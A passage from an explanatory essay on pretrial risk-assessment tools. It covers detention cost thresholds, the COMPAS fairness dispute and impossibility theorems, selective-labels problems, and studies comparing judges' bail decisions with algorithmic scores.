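The analogy is imperfect, as Pollanen accepts. A standard of proof concerns how sure a judge must be of a fact, and the fact in a federal hearing is that no condition of release would reasonably assure safety. A judge could be certain that someone has a 20 percent chance of killing a witness, and think that no reasonable person would call the witness safe. Requiring a 50 percent chance would mean releasing that defendant. A fixed benchmark also sets the same threshold for a shove and a murder.

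Weighing costs avoids this problem. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson imagines ten people who each have a 10 percent risk of committing an aggravated assault. If detaining a felony defendant before trial costs an estimated $40,300 on average, jailing all ten costs $403,000 and prevents one assault, which costs society about $120,000. Detention breaks even only when each person's risk is about 34 percent. At the 8.6 percent rate of the PSA's flagged group, jailing someone would cost roughly four times as much as the violence it prevented, if that violence were typically an aggravated assault.

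These sums are rough, and the $40,300 is probably much too low. It includes about $1,050 for 90 days of lost freedom, an estimate based on what defendants were willing to pay for bail. People who cannot afford bail may value their freedom far more. A higher figure would raise the break-even risk.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine both spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime, and to compare the two, which avoids putting a price on freedom. The median answer was that one day in jail is as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or had been victims themselves.

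If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, then detaining someone for a month is worth it only if that person would almost certainly commit a crime at least that serious within the month. In the studies of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, even the highest-risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of a violent rearrest within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 people for a month to prevent one violent offense. The PSA's figure of 8.6 percent over six months is about 1.4 percent a month if the risk is spread evenly, which means jailing about 70 people. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who warrant detention.

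Answers to a hypothetical question may not reveal how bad jail is, but the figures would have to be wrong by a factor of 40 to justify detention on the COMPAS score alone. The more serious dispute is over how much the accused person's suffering should count. Stevenson and Mayson give the accused person's welfare the same weight as the potential victim's, because the accused is legally innocent. They suspect that courts detain so many people partly because judges give the accused's welfare less weight without saying so. They also admit that equal weight can seem unjust when the accused has credibly threatened a particular person.

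Mayson uses another example to test the intuition that defendants deserve less protection than other people. A state runs a risk tool at its motor vehicle offices and jails every visitor who has at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would be appalled, yet a Florida pretrial tool rates a defendant with the same chance "high risk". Mayson finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat the two differently if they are equally dangerous. An arrest saves the state the trouble of finding the person, but in the cost example this lowers the break-even risk by less than one percentage point.

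The best argument for detaining people at low probabilities of violence applies to the gravest crimes. If preventing a murder were worth a hypothetical $4 million, detention costing $40,300 would break even at a risk of about 1 percent. This argument is strong when there is a particular reason to fear a killing. It gives little support to detaining people on a general violence flag, which covers everything from assault to murder, because few violent arrests are for murder and most flagged people's chance of a murder arrest is far below 8 percent.

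Low base rates limit prediction even when the benchmark is below 50 percent. Mayson's 34 percent still requires a likelihood ratio of about 16 at a 3 percent base rate. At that base rate, a court that detains people on a flag with a ratio of 4 is accepting a threshold of 11 percent, whether or not it says so.

A judge may have other evidence besides the flag. Suppose the judge also hears a credible report that the accused has threatened to attack a former partner, and that such reports are ten times as common among people who go on to be violent as among people who don't. If that ratio is the same for flagged and unflagged people, the report raises a flagged person's risk in the invented court from 11 to 55 percent, and an unflagged person's from 2 to 17 percent. The report raises the risk more than the flag does, but the flag still makes a large difference once the threat is known. A tool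 that is far too weak to justify detention by itself could therefore change the decision when the judge also has strong evidence of another kind.

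## Can a score treat racial groups fairly when their recorded arrest rates differ?

Arrest records are an inaccurate measure of offending. But even if every new arrest marked a real offense and every offense were recorded, a pretrial score could still treat racial groups unequally, because the groups' rates of new arrest differ. No realistic score can pass every common test of equal treatment at once when those rates differ.

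### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict between these tests became public through COMPAS, which courts in Broward County, Florida, used when setting bail. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's investigation of the tool, took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked their records for the next two years. The tool made different errors for Black and white defendants:

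| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk, among people with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Angwin and colleagues concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for Black and white people, because about 60 percent of those who received one in each group had a new arrest. As Mayson recounts, independent researchers also found that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants.

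Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica compared the two groups' error rates, and Northpointe compared the positive predictive value of a high-risk rating. A defendant who intends to stay out of trouble has reason to care about the error rates, while a judge needs the predictive value to interpret a rating.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large racial gap remained with a stricter cut-off for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova accounted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge.

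### Why no tool could satisfy both sides

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a county scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and that 40 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B will have a new arrest. In both groups, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who will have a new arrest (its sensitivity), and 60 percent of the people it flags will have one (its positive predictive value).

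| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| People with no new arrest | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 10% |

In both groups, 40 percent of flags are wrong, so a flag is equally reliable in each, which was Northpointe's defense. But a person who stays out of trouble is almost three times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B, and ProPublica complained about this kind of disparity. The tool makes twice as many right flags in Group A, and because the share of wrong flags is the same in both groups, it also makes twice as many wrong ones. Group A also has fewer people who stay out of trouble, only 600, so each of them is even more likely to be wrongly flagged.

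Chouldechova gives the general formula, in which p is the base rate:

False positive rate = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × sensitivity

If a score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity for two groups, its false positive rates can be equal only if the groups' base rates are equal. In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. With equal PPV and sensitivity, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest than of the white defendants who did.

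Designers can choose which equality to give up. To lower Group A's false positive rate to 10 percent while keeping 60 percent of its flags correct, the tool would have to flag only 150 people in that group, 90 of them correctly. It would then miss 310 of the 400 people with a new arrest, up from 160. Chouldechova calculated that a similar change in Broward County would make the tool miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, up from 28 percent.

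The designers could instead equalize the rates of both kinds of error across the groups by wrongly flagging 213 people in Group B rather than 80. Then only 36 percent of the flags in Group B would be correct. This would make the tool worse for Group B without helping anyone in Group A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

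- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent have the outcome.
- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. To see why, let x be the average score of people who will have the outcome and y the average score of people who will not, and suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

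p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

This rearranges to:

p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect tool, for which x = 1 and y = 0 and the division is impossible.

A calibrated tool for the two invented groups might give everyone a score of either 60 or 10 percent. To match the base rates, it would have to give the higher score to 600 people in Group A and 200 in Group B. People who are not rearrested would then have an average score of 30 percent in Group A and 15 percent in Group B. If the court flagged everyone with the higher score, the false positive rates would be 40 and 10 percent, a wider gap than before.

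Kleinberg and colleagues show that a tool can't even come close to meeting all three conditions unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

### Does a tool make the disparity worse?

According to Abebe and colleagues, critics infer from results like these that any feasible tool may "amplify longstanding disparities" by predicting too many arrests among stigmatized groups. The critics are right that the burden will be unequal wherever a flag leads to harsher treatment. Chouldechova proves that, among people with no new arrest, the gap between two groups' average penalties equals the gap in their false positive rates times the extra penalty for a flag. If the county jailed everyone it flagged for 30 days, people who would not have been arrested again would spend an average of 8 days in jail in Group A and 3 days in Group B.

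But a calibrated tool does not predict too many arrests for either group. In the table above, the tool flags 400 people in Group A, and 400 people in that group have a new arrest, though not all of them were flagged. A score can exaggerate a group's offending if police arrest its members more readily, but that error comes from faulty records, not from unequal base rates.

A tool can amplify a disparity or only reproduce it, depending on the tool and the cut-off. In the table, Group A has twice as many new arrests as Group B and twice as many flags, so the ratio is unchanged. The calibrated tool with two scores gives Group A three times as many high scores as Group B. Broward County was closer to the second case. Black defendants were 1.3 times as likely as white defendants to have a new arrest but, by ProPublica's error rates, about 1.7 times as likely to be rated high risk.

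Critics of broad arrest measures often want tools to predict violence instead. That outcome may be more legally relevant, but it may still leave a large racial disparity in the scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants in Broward County had a new arrest for violence. This gap is smaller in percentage points than the gap for all arrests but larger as a ratio, about 1.75 to 1.

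### Mayson's mirror

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson argues that the disparity comes from prediction itself, whatever the method, and compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If Black people were arrested more often in the past, an accurate forecast will predict more arrests for them in the future, whoever makes it. An algorithm reflects recorded data precisely, while a judge's intuition reflects anecdotes less clearly. In her view, a court that gives up the tool keeps the inequality and loses the means of seeing it. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues supports part of this argument, since it covers any way of assigning scores, including by people.

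Mayson also rejects the demand for equal error rates. That demand treats people as alike if they have the same eventual outcome. Nobody knows those outcomes at a bail hearing, so she thinks it makes no sense to base a risk score on them. She would treat two people alike if they present the same risk.

Equalizing error rates across racial groups usually requires treating people with the same estimated risk differently. A court might have to label white defendants high risk at a 15 percent chance of arrest or higher, but Black defendants only at 25 percent or higher. Someone with a 20 percent chance would then be high risk if white but not if Black.

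Mayson's argument is convincing about how to score one person, but it doesn't settle whether the overall result is acceptable. A tax office can't know in advance which taxpayers are honest, but it can count afterwards how many honest people it audited in each neighborhood and decide that the audits aren't worth the burden. Mayson leaves room for a similar conclusion about prediction. If its racial impact outweighs its benefits, she wants courts to openly debate giving it up, not quietly undermine it by adjusting the scores.

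In doubting that algorithms should be discarded, she assumes that judges would keep making predictions without them. She expects those predictions to produce more racial disparity than a tool would, though she admits that the evidence that tools are more accurate is not conclusive. Her comparison does not apply to a rule that releases most people automatically.

### Who would gain from equal error rates?

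Corbett-Davies and Goel object on more practical grounds that equal error rates can hurt the people they are meant to protect. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone, set where the benefits of detention equal its drawbacks. In their example the cut-off is 25 percent, so society would jail four people to prevent one violent crime.

To equalize false positive rates in the Broward data with the least total harm, a court would have to detain white defendants above a risk of about 17 percent and Black defendants above about 31 percent. (The paper reverses these two figures, but its conclusions make sense only in this order.) The court would then jail white defendants with a 20 percent risk, although detaining them does more harm than it prevents, and release Black defendants with a 28 percent risk. Since most victims of violence know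 their attacker, much of the harm from those releases would fall on other Black people.

Equalizing false positive rates may do considerable harm overall. Mayson cites an earlier analysis of the Broward data, also by Corbett-Davies and others, which estimated that doing so without jailing more people would raise violent crime by 7 percent. It also estimated that 17 percent of the people in jail would be low-risk defendants whose detention was unwarranted.

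Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a group's false positive rate can fall because police treat the group worse. Suppose police start arresting members of Group A for minor drug offenses and bring in 400 more people. The tool flags none of them, and none is arrested again. The group now has 1,000 people who are not rearrested instead of 600, so its false positive rate drops from 26.7 to 16 percent, which makes the tool look fairer.

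Making predictions less accurate can have a similar effect. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel equalized the false positive rates by blurring the scores of Black defendants until the AUC, the usual measure of ranking accuracy, fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The scores were then barely better than random guessing, and the Black defendants above the cut-off were there mostly by chance.

Calibration, the vendor's defense, does not prove fairness either. Suppose the two invented groups live in separate neighborhoods and the tool considers only a person's address. It gives everyone in Group A a score of 40 percent and everyone in Group B 20 percent. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 30 percent, the court would jail all of Group A, including the 600 people who would have stayed out of trouble, and none of Group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such a scheme to redlining,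 the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a strong case for a single cut-off if the cut-off is right and the costs of detention are the same for everyone. They concede that detaining a Black defendant may cost society more than detaining a white one, which could justify different cut-offs. A larger problem is that courts may be using cut-offs that are much too low. Suppose detention is worth its cost only at a risk of 34 percent or more, as in Mayson's earlier calculation, but a court detains people from 10 percent. Raising the cut-off to 20 percent for Black defendants alone would then spare some of them a detention whose costs exceed its benefits, and it would not harm Black communities in the way Corbett-Davies and Goel describe. But raising the cut-off for everyone would do more good, without requiring the court to consider race.

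### Separate cut-offs and the law

Chouldechova is more open to different cut-offs for different groups. She notes that accepting a small difference in how reliable a flag is for Black and white defendants gives designers a wide choice of error rates. In a longer 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have gone further by requiring pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups.

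Separate cut-offs for each racial group are hard to defend legally because they explicitly sort people by race. Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, courts uphold government decisions based explicitly on race only for a compelling reason. A race-neutral rule with unequal effects does not violate the guarantee unless it was adopted for a discriminatory purpose. A county would therefore have more trouble defending separate cut-offs that correct the gap than a single cut-off that leaves it in place. In 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, which suggests that it would be skeptical of race-specific cut-offs for bail.

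Some ways of reducing the gap carry more legal risk than others. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that taking race into account is not always discrimination, and that the strictest review applies only to strategies that classify people by race or treat them differently because of it. On that reasoning, a county that compared several race-blind formulas and chose the one with the smallest gap would have a stronger legal position than one that gave each race its own cut-off.

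Ignoring a trait such as sex can also make a score less fair. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 had a new arrest, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Wisconsin uses separate scales for men and women for this reason, and its highest court accepted the practice in a 2016 sentencing case. Ignoring race could have the same effect if, for instance, an old arrest is weaker evidence of risk for people whom police arrest more readily.

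A county could also keep the same scores and reduce the penalty for being flagged. By Chouldechova's formula, the unequal burden shrinks in proportion to that penalty. If a flag led only to a text message, the 160 people wrongly flagged in Group A would lose almost nothing. If it led to a free ride to court, the group with more wrong flags would get more help. Mayson wants courts to respond to risk with such support whenever they can. But many conditions of release, such as weekly check-ins, fall between help and punishment.

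### What counts against tools in particular

Judges face the same trade-off as tools when base rates differ, but the size of the gap in false positive rates depends on how well a method distinguishes people who would be arrested from those who would not. A judge who questions the accused may do this better than a tool. If judges identified half of the wrongly flagged people in each invented group at a hearing, the false positive rates would fall from 26.7 and 10 percent to 13.3 and 5 percent, and the gap would halve. This works only if judges can recognize those people.

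A tool can also add to an existing disparity. A judge who sees in the shoplifting suspect's file that he missed a hearing may count it against him. His PSA score already includes points for that hearing, so the judge would be counting it twice if he added the two together. This mistake would fall more heavily on a group whose members have longer records. Mayson warns of such compounding and lists other risks of algorithms: people may defer to a score because it looks scientific, some formulas are secret, and a mistake in a formula affects everyone it scores.

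The usual tests would not reveal the unequal burden. A review of 11 studies, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that pretrial tools generally predicted about as well for different racial groups, though three studies found that they predicted less well for defendants of color. The studies mostly tested whether a score was equally reliable in each group, the standard that COMPAS met. A court could read such a study and conclude that its tool was unbiased without learning that one group had more than twice the false positive rate of another.

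A county that knows who was arrested again can easily fix this by calculating and publishing both figures, but it can't do so for a judge who never writes down an estimate.

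## Do tools predict better than judges?

Desmarais and other defenders of the tools want critics to compare a tool's mistakes with a judge's, not with perfection. Several research teams have tried to make this comparison, and it is harder than it sounds.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing tools with judges is hard because bail decisions affect which outcomes can be observed. If a judge jails someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court, an outcome the tools are supposed to predict. Court records therefore contain meaningful outcomes only for people whom judges released, a gap that researchers call **selective labels**. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate the problem.

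Researchers can check a tool's prediction against the outcome when a judge releases someone the tool rated as too risky, but not when a judge jails someone the tool rated as safe, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. The hope that tools could help courts jail fewer people depends on this second group.

Researchers could assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people of the same age, with the same charge and record, but the judge may have known something that the data leave out. Suppose an officer's report mentions a packed suitcase and a one-way ticket. If judges jail people like that and release others with the same record, the jailed people are riskier, and the assumption makes a tool that recommends releasing them look safer than it is. The assumption does little harm if the judge's reason had nothing to do with risk, such as dislike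 of a tattoo. So researchers can't choose a good way to estimate how jailed people would have behaved without some view on whether judges know useful things that a tool doesn't, which is much of what the comparison is supposed to find out.

### Five ways to fill the gap

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained models to predict missed court dates, using 90,732 public court records from Pennsylvania from January 2016 to June 2020. Only 0.01 percent of defendants denied bail had a missed date on file, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. Steging and Zbiegień treated the outcomes of these defendants as unknown, along with those of people who had not paid their bail in full and so usually stayed in jail too.

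They then dealt with the unknown outcomes in five ways, each requiring an assumption that nobody can check. The last column of the table applies these methods to the invented court. In this example, the court jailed 250 people in addition to the 1,000 it released, and released people with records similar to those of the jailed missed court 28 percent of the time.

| Treatment of jailed people | Untestable assumption | Estimated rate of missed dates if the court had released all 1,250 |
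|---|---|---|
| Keep the record, which shows that they came to court | They would also have come if released | 12% |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants | 15% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judges, and every defendant had some chance of release | 18% |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released people | The measure of similarity captures what matters | 18% |
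| Count them all as missing court | The judges were right about every one of them | 32% |

Steging and Zbiegień trained a logistic regression model and two types of model that combine hundreds of decision trees. How they handled jailed people in the data changed the predictions more than the type of model did. Giving extra weight to people similar to those jailed produced almost the same predictions as leaving jailed people out, but the other three treatments produced clearly different ones. The treatment also affected which facts mattered most. In the model they examined most closely, 21 facts ranked among the 15 most important under at least one treatment, but only nine did under all five.

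These results don't mean that real tools are this unstable. Steging and Zbiegień suggest two of the treatments mainly as lower and upper bounds because they are so extreme. The models were meant to illustrate the problem, not to be good tools, and they were weak even where the outcome was known. They scored about 10 or 11 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But a designer who loads the court's data without thinking about it keeps the record as it stands, which teaches a model that the people judges trusted least are the most reliable. The PSA's developers avoided that mistake by studying only released people. Their approach is sound only if judges jailed people for reasons already in the records or unrelated to risk.

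Steging and Zbiegień add the legal concern that defendants can dispute a missed court date in the court's files but not one that a tool's designer has filled in, because they cannot prove what they would have done if a judge had released them.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York City

Differences between judges offer a partial way around the problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used them to study New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The city suited the study because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The law also required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so they were supposed to assess roughly what the model predicted.

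Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then compared lenient judges with strict ones. In a made-up example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar people. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. The strict judge jails 100 more people and prevents 15 missed court dates, which is no better than jailing 100 of the lenient judge's 900 at random would be expected to do.

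Suppose researchers pick out the 100 people the model rates as riskiest among the lenient judge's 900 defendants. If 35 of those 100 missed court, jailing all 100 would have prevented 35 missed dates, more than twice as many as the strict judge prevented by jailing the same number of extra people. The outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 900.

As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the findings, strict judges jailed additional people from the whole range of risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Judges in general released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent.

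This method can show what would happen if a court used the model to jail more people, but not what would happen if the court released people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. For those people, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under several assumptions about information the judges might have had that was missing from the data.

In the simulations, a court that followed the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as before, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. At that upper limit, a court that jails 250 of every 1,000 people arrested would jail about 105 fewer. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

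Some of the judges' errors followed a pattern. They often released high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the current charge was serious. More surprisingly, a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Such a model copies a judge's general habits but not the variation from one case to the next, so inconsistency was probably part of the judges' problem.

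### How far the New York result goes

"Crime" in this study meant mainly a missed court date, so the 24.7 percent reduction is largely in missed hearings, not in robberies or assaults.

The judges may also have had aims beyond those the law gave them. If a judge releases a riskier defendant so that the defendant can keep a job, a simple comparison would wrongly count that as a prediction error. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains remained when they allowed for concerns about employment and marital status, but judges might care about other things too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, which used the same data but assumed less about what judges want. It estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions where those mistakes occurred gave better results, but replacing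 every decision was clearly better only under some views of how to weigh jail against misconduct.

No court has used this model, and one formula's success doesn't carry over to another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and others that compared judges working alone with the PSA's recommendations. The judges could choose a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or a small or large cash bond. The PSA's recommendations had a higher overall error rate and more false positives than the judges' decisions, which suggests that following them would have led to more needless cash bail. Each county decides what to recommend for each score, so some of that harshness may come from the local framework rather than the formula.

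Results are also mixed in laboratory studies, where people recruited online see the same facts as a formula and sometimes match its accuracy but sometimes do worse. They did relatively well in a study where they learned after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in studies without that feedback. Bail judges get no such feedback about people who stay in jail, and they have to sort through many more irrelevant details.

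### A checklist with two facts

A court might not need a machine-learning model to get gains like those simulated for New York. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large urban prosecutor's office between 2010 and 2015. By law, the judges there could not consider danger to the public, only whether the person would come back to court. Jung and colleagues reduced that question to a checklist of age and past missed court dates:

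| Age | Points | Past missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or older | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Suppose a court requires bail from anyone with more than 10 points and releases everyone else on recognizance. The 21-year-old shoplifting suspect, who has missed one hearing, gets 12 points and has to post bail. If he were 26, he would get 10 and be released. A person over 50 can never get more than 10, so the court would release them no matter how many hearings they had missed.

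Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would raise the share of defendants released on recognizance, without bail, from 69 to 84 percent, while the share who miss court would rise from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. The checklist did about as well as a machine-learning model that used 64 facts. Statistical rules of this kind did better than nearly all of the 23 judges who had handled at least 1,000 cases.

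Some judges released more than 90 percent of defendants on recognizance, while others released only 50 percent. As a group, they released young people with four or more missed court dates about as often as older people with one. Judges may already be using short, unwritten checklists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of three-quarters of the participants. If so, the tool's advantage comes less from handling many facts than from using better ones in the same way every time.

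Jung and colleagues also had to fill in missing outcomes. They used the actual outcome where the checklist agreed with the judge, and an estimate based on similar defendants elsewhere. The estimate assumes that judges acted on nothing useful beyond the recorded facts, which may not be quite right. Of the people who had to post bail, 45 percent eventually got out, and by the study's figures about a fifth of those missed court, compared with 15 percent of people released on recognizance. The judges were probably doing better than guessing, though the recorded facts may explain the difference.

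Jung and colleagues tested how much unrecorded information could matter by supposing that a trait missing from the data, such as seeming sympathetic, doubled a person's odds of release and also doubled or halved their odds of missing court. The estimated rate of missed court dates typically moved by half a percentage point. When the trait tripled the odds, the rate moved by about one point, so that at worst the rule would cause about 13 extra missed dates per 1,000 defendants instead of 3. That is still a modest harm to accept for releasing 150 more people without bail, at least if a missed date mostly means rescheduling a hearing.

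They also estimated the effect of the checklist separately for each judge, using only that judge's cases. The estimated rate of missed court dates was roughly 12 to 14 percent every time, even for judges who agreed with the checklist in nearly 80 percent of their cases, where most of the outcomes were known.

### Judges who overrule a tool

In practice, judges see the score and can ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how judges responded to a tool's recommendations in 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and, separately, on their risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges jailed 12 percent of the people the tool recommended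 releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended jailing.

A judge may overrule the tool because she thinks the city jails too many people, which is a preference rather than a prediction error. To set such preferences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85 percent with the lowest scores. The judge had jailed some of those people, so no one observed how they would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as the New York study did. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so their cases come close to showing how that whole group behaves. From the trend across all the judges, the researchers estimated what would happen if the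 court released the whole group.

The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. The people the judges released missed court or had a new arrest 2.4 percentage points more often than the people the tool would have released at the same rates. By the same method, 69 percent of the judges would have done better releasing the same number of people at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violence.

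Angelova and colleagues needed the assignment of cases to judges to estimate how many judges did worse than the tool. They also tried assuming that every jailed person would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Between these two extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

Extending a trend can also produce errors. An estimated 14.7 percent of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9 percent of those they did release. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, this implies a rate of only about 9 percent for those they jailed. That is hard to believe, because about four in ten of the jailed defendants had the tool's top score for new arrests. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about two points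 either way, and at the top of that range the rate for jailed defendants would be about 21 percent.

The evidence that most judges do worse than the tool is therefore much stronger than the evidence that most do worse than chance. Under a more cautious version of the method, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. That version extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumed the best and worst cases for everyone else.

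### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues found no clear difference between the better and worse judges in experience, sex, race, political party, whether they had a law degree, or how often they overruled the tool. But former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups used the facts behind the score in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else in the file. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose charge involved violence against an adult, which did predict it. The weaker judges also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

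The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not fall. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

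In this city, the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among people who posed the same risk. About a third of all the judges had smaller gaps than the tool would have produced, and some of them were also more accurate than the tool.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use in deciding which judges should be free to overrule the tool. The city is also an unfavorable place to look for good judgment. Judges there usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never came. The study is therefore good evidence about judges who read a file, but weak evidence about judges who question the accused and listen to lawyers.

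### Better at predicting what?

Critics can accept all these results and still object that predicting a flawed outcome more accurately is no gain. The studies count missed court dates and arrests, so a more accurate tool might only be better at finding people who can't get a day off work or who live where police make the most arrests.

Flawed outcome measures can also make judges look worse than they are. Suppose a judge knows that police in one district arrest people for things they ignore elsewhere. She discounts a young man's two old arrests there and releases him against the tool's advice. Two months later, police arrest him for driving on a suspended license. In the comparison, this counts as her mistake and the tool's success, although she may have been right that he was no danger to anyone.

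The objection is strongest when the outcome is arrest of any kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in studies that count missed court dates, because those records depend less on how many police a city has and where it sends them. The New York and checklist studies relied mainly or entirely on missed dates, so they face a different objection, that missing court is not the same as fleeing. For violence, the best evidence here is that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city still had weaker records when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests, though these are also an imperfect measure.

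Defenders also have a good case for the tools when they reduce jailing, even if missed hearings are a poor measure of flight. If a court could jail 40 percent fewer people without any more missed hearings, the people it spared jail would be better off. This argument depends on courts using the tools to release people, which is up to the judges and officials who set the policy. Trials have tested what judges do when they are given the scores.

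The objection also gives no support to unaided judges, because records that can't show that tools predict danger better than judges can't show the reverse either. Anyone who wants courts to return to judges' own estimates needs evidence that judges notice real signs of risk. The best evidence so far is that about one judge in ten predicted better than the tool in the mid-Atlantic city.

The study of the mid-Atlantic city gives more support to critics who want courts to release most people automatically. If its estimate of 14.7 percent is right, releasing everyone would have sent home about 170 more people for every 1,000 arrested, and about 15 more people would have missed court or been arrested again. At the top of the margin of error, those 15 would be about 35.

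## What changed in courts that adopted tools?

A tool that predicts better than most judges makes no difference unless judges act on its scores. Studies of whether they do range from before-and-after comparisons to randomized trials, and most have found that decisions changed only a little.

### Kentucky's early rise in release

Kentucky has the longest record. Its courts have used a risk score since 1976, and a state law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider it and recommended no money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) reports that in the months before the law took effect, about 90 percent of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges set no money bail in only 32 percent of those cases.

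The score came from 12 questions. The shoplifting suspect would have received 7 points for his pending drug charge, 2 for his misdemeanor conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. His total of 11 is a moderate score, so the law would have recommended release without money bail. If he had also lacked a verified local address (2 points) and a verified means of support (1 point), he would have reached 14, the lowest score classed as high, and the law would have made no recommendation.

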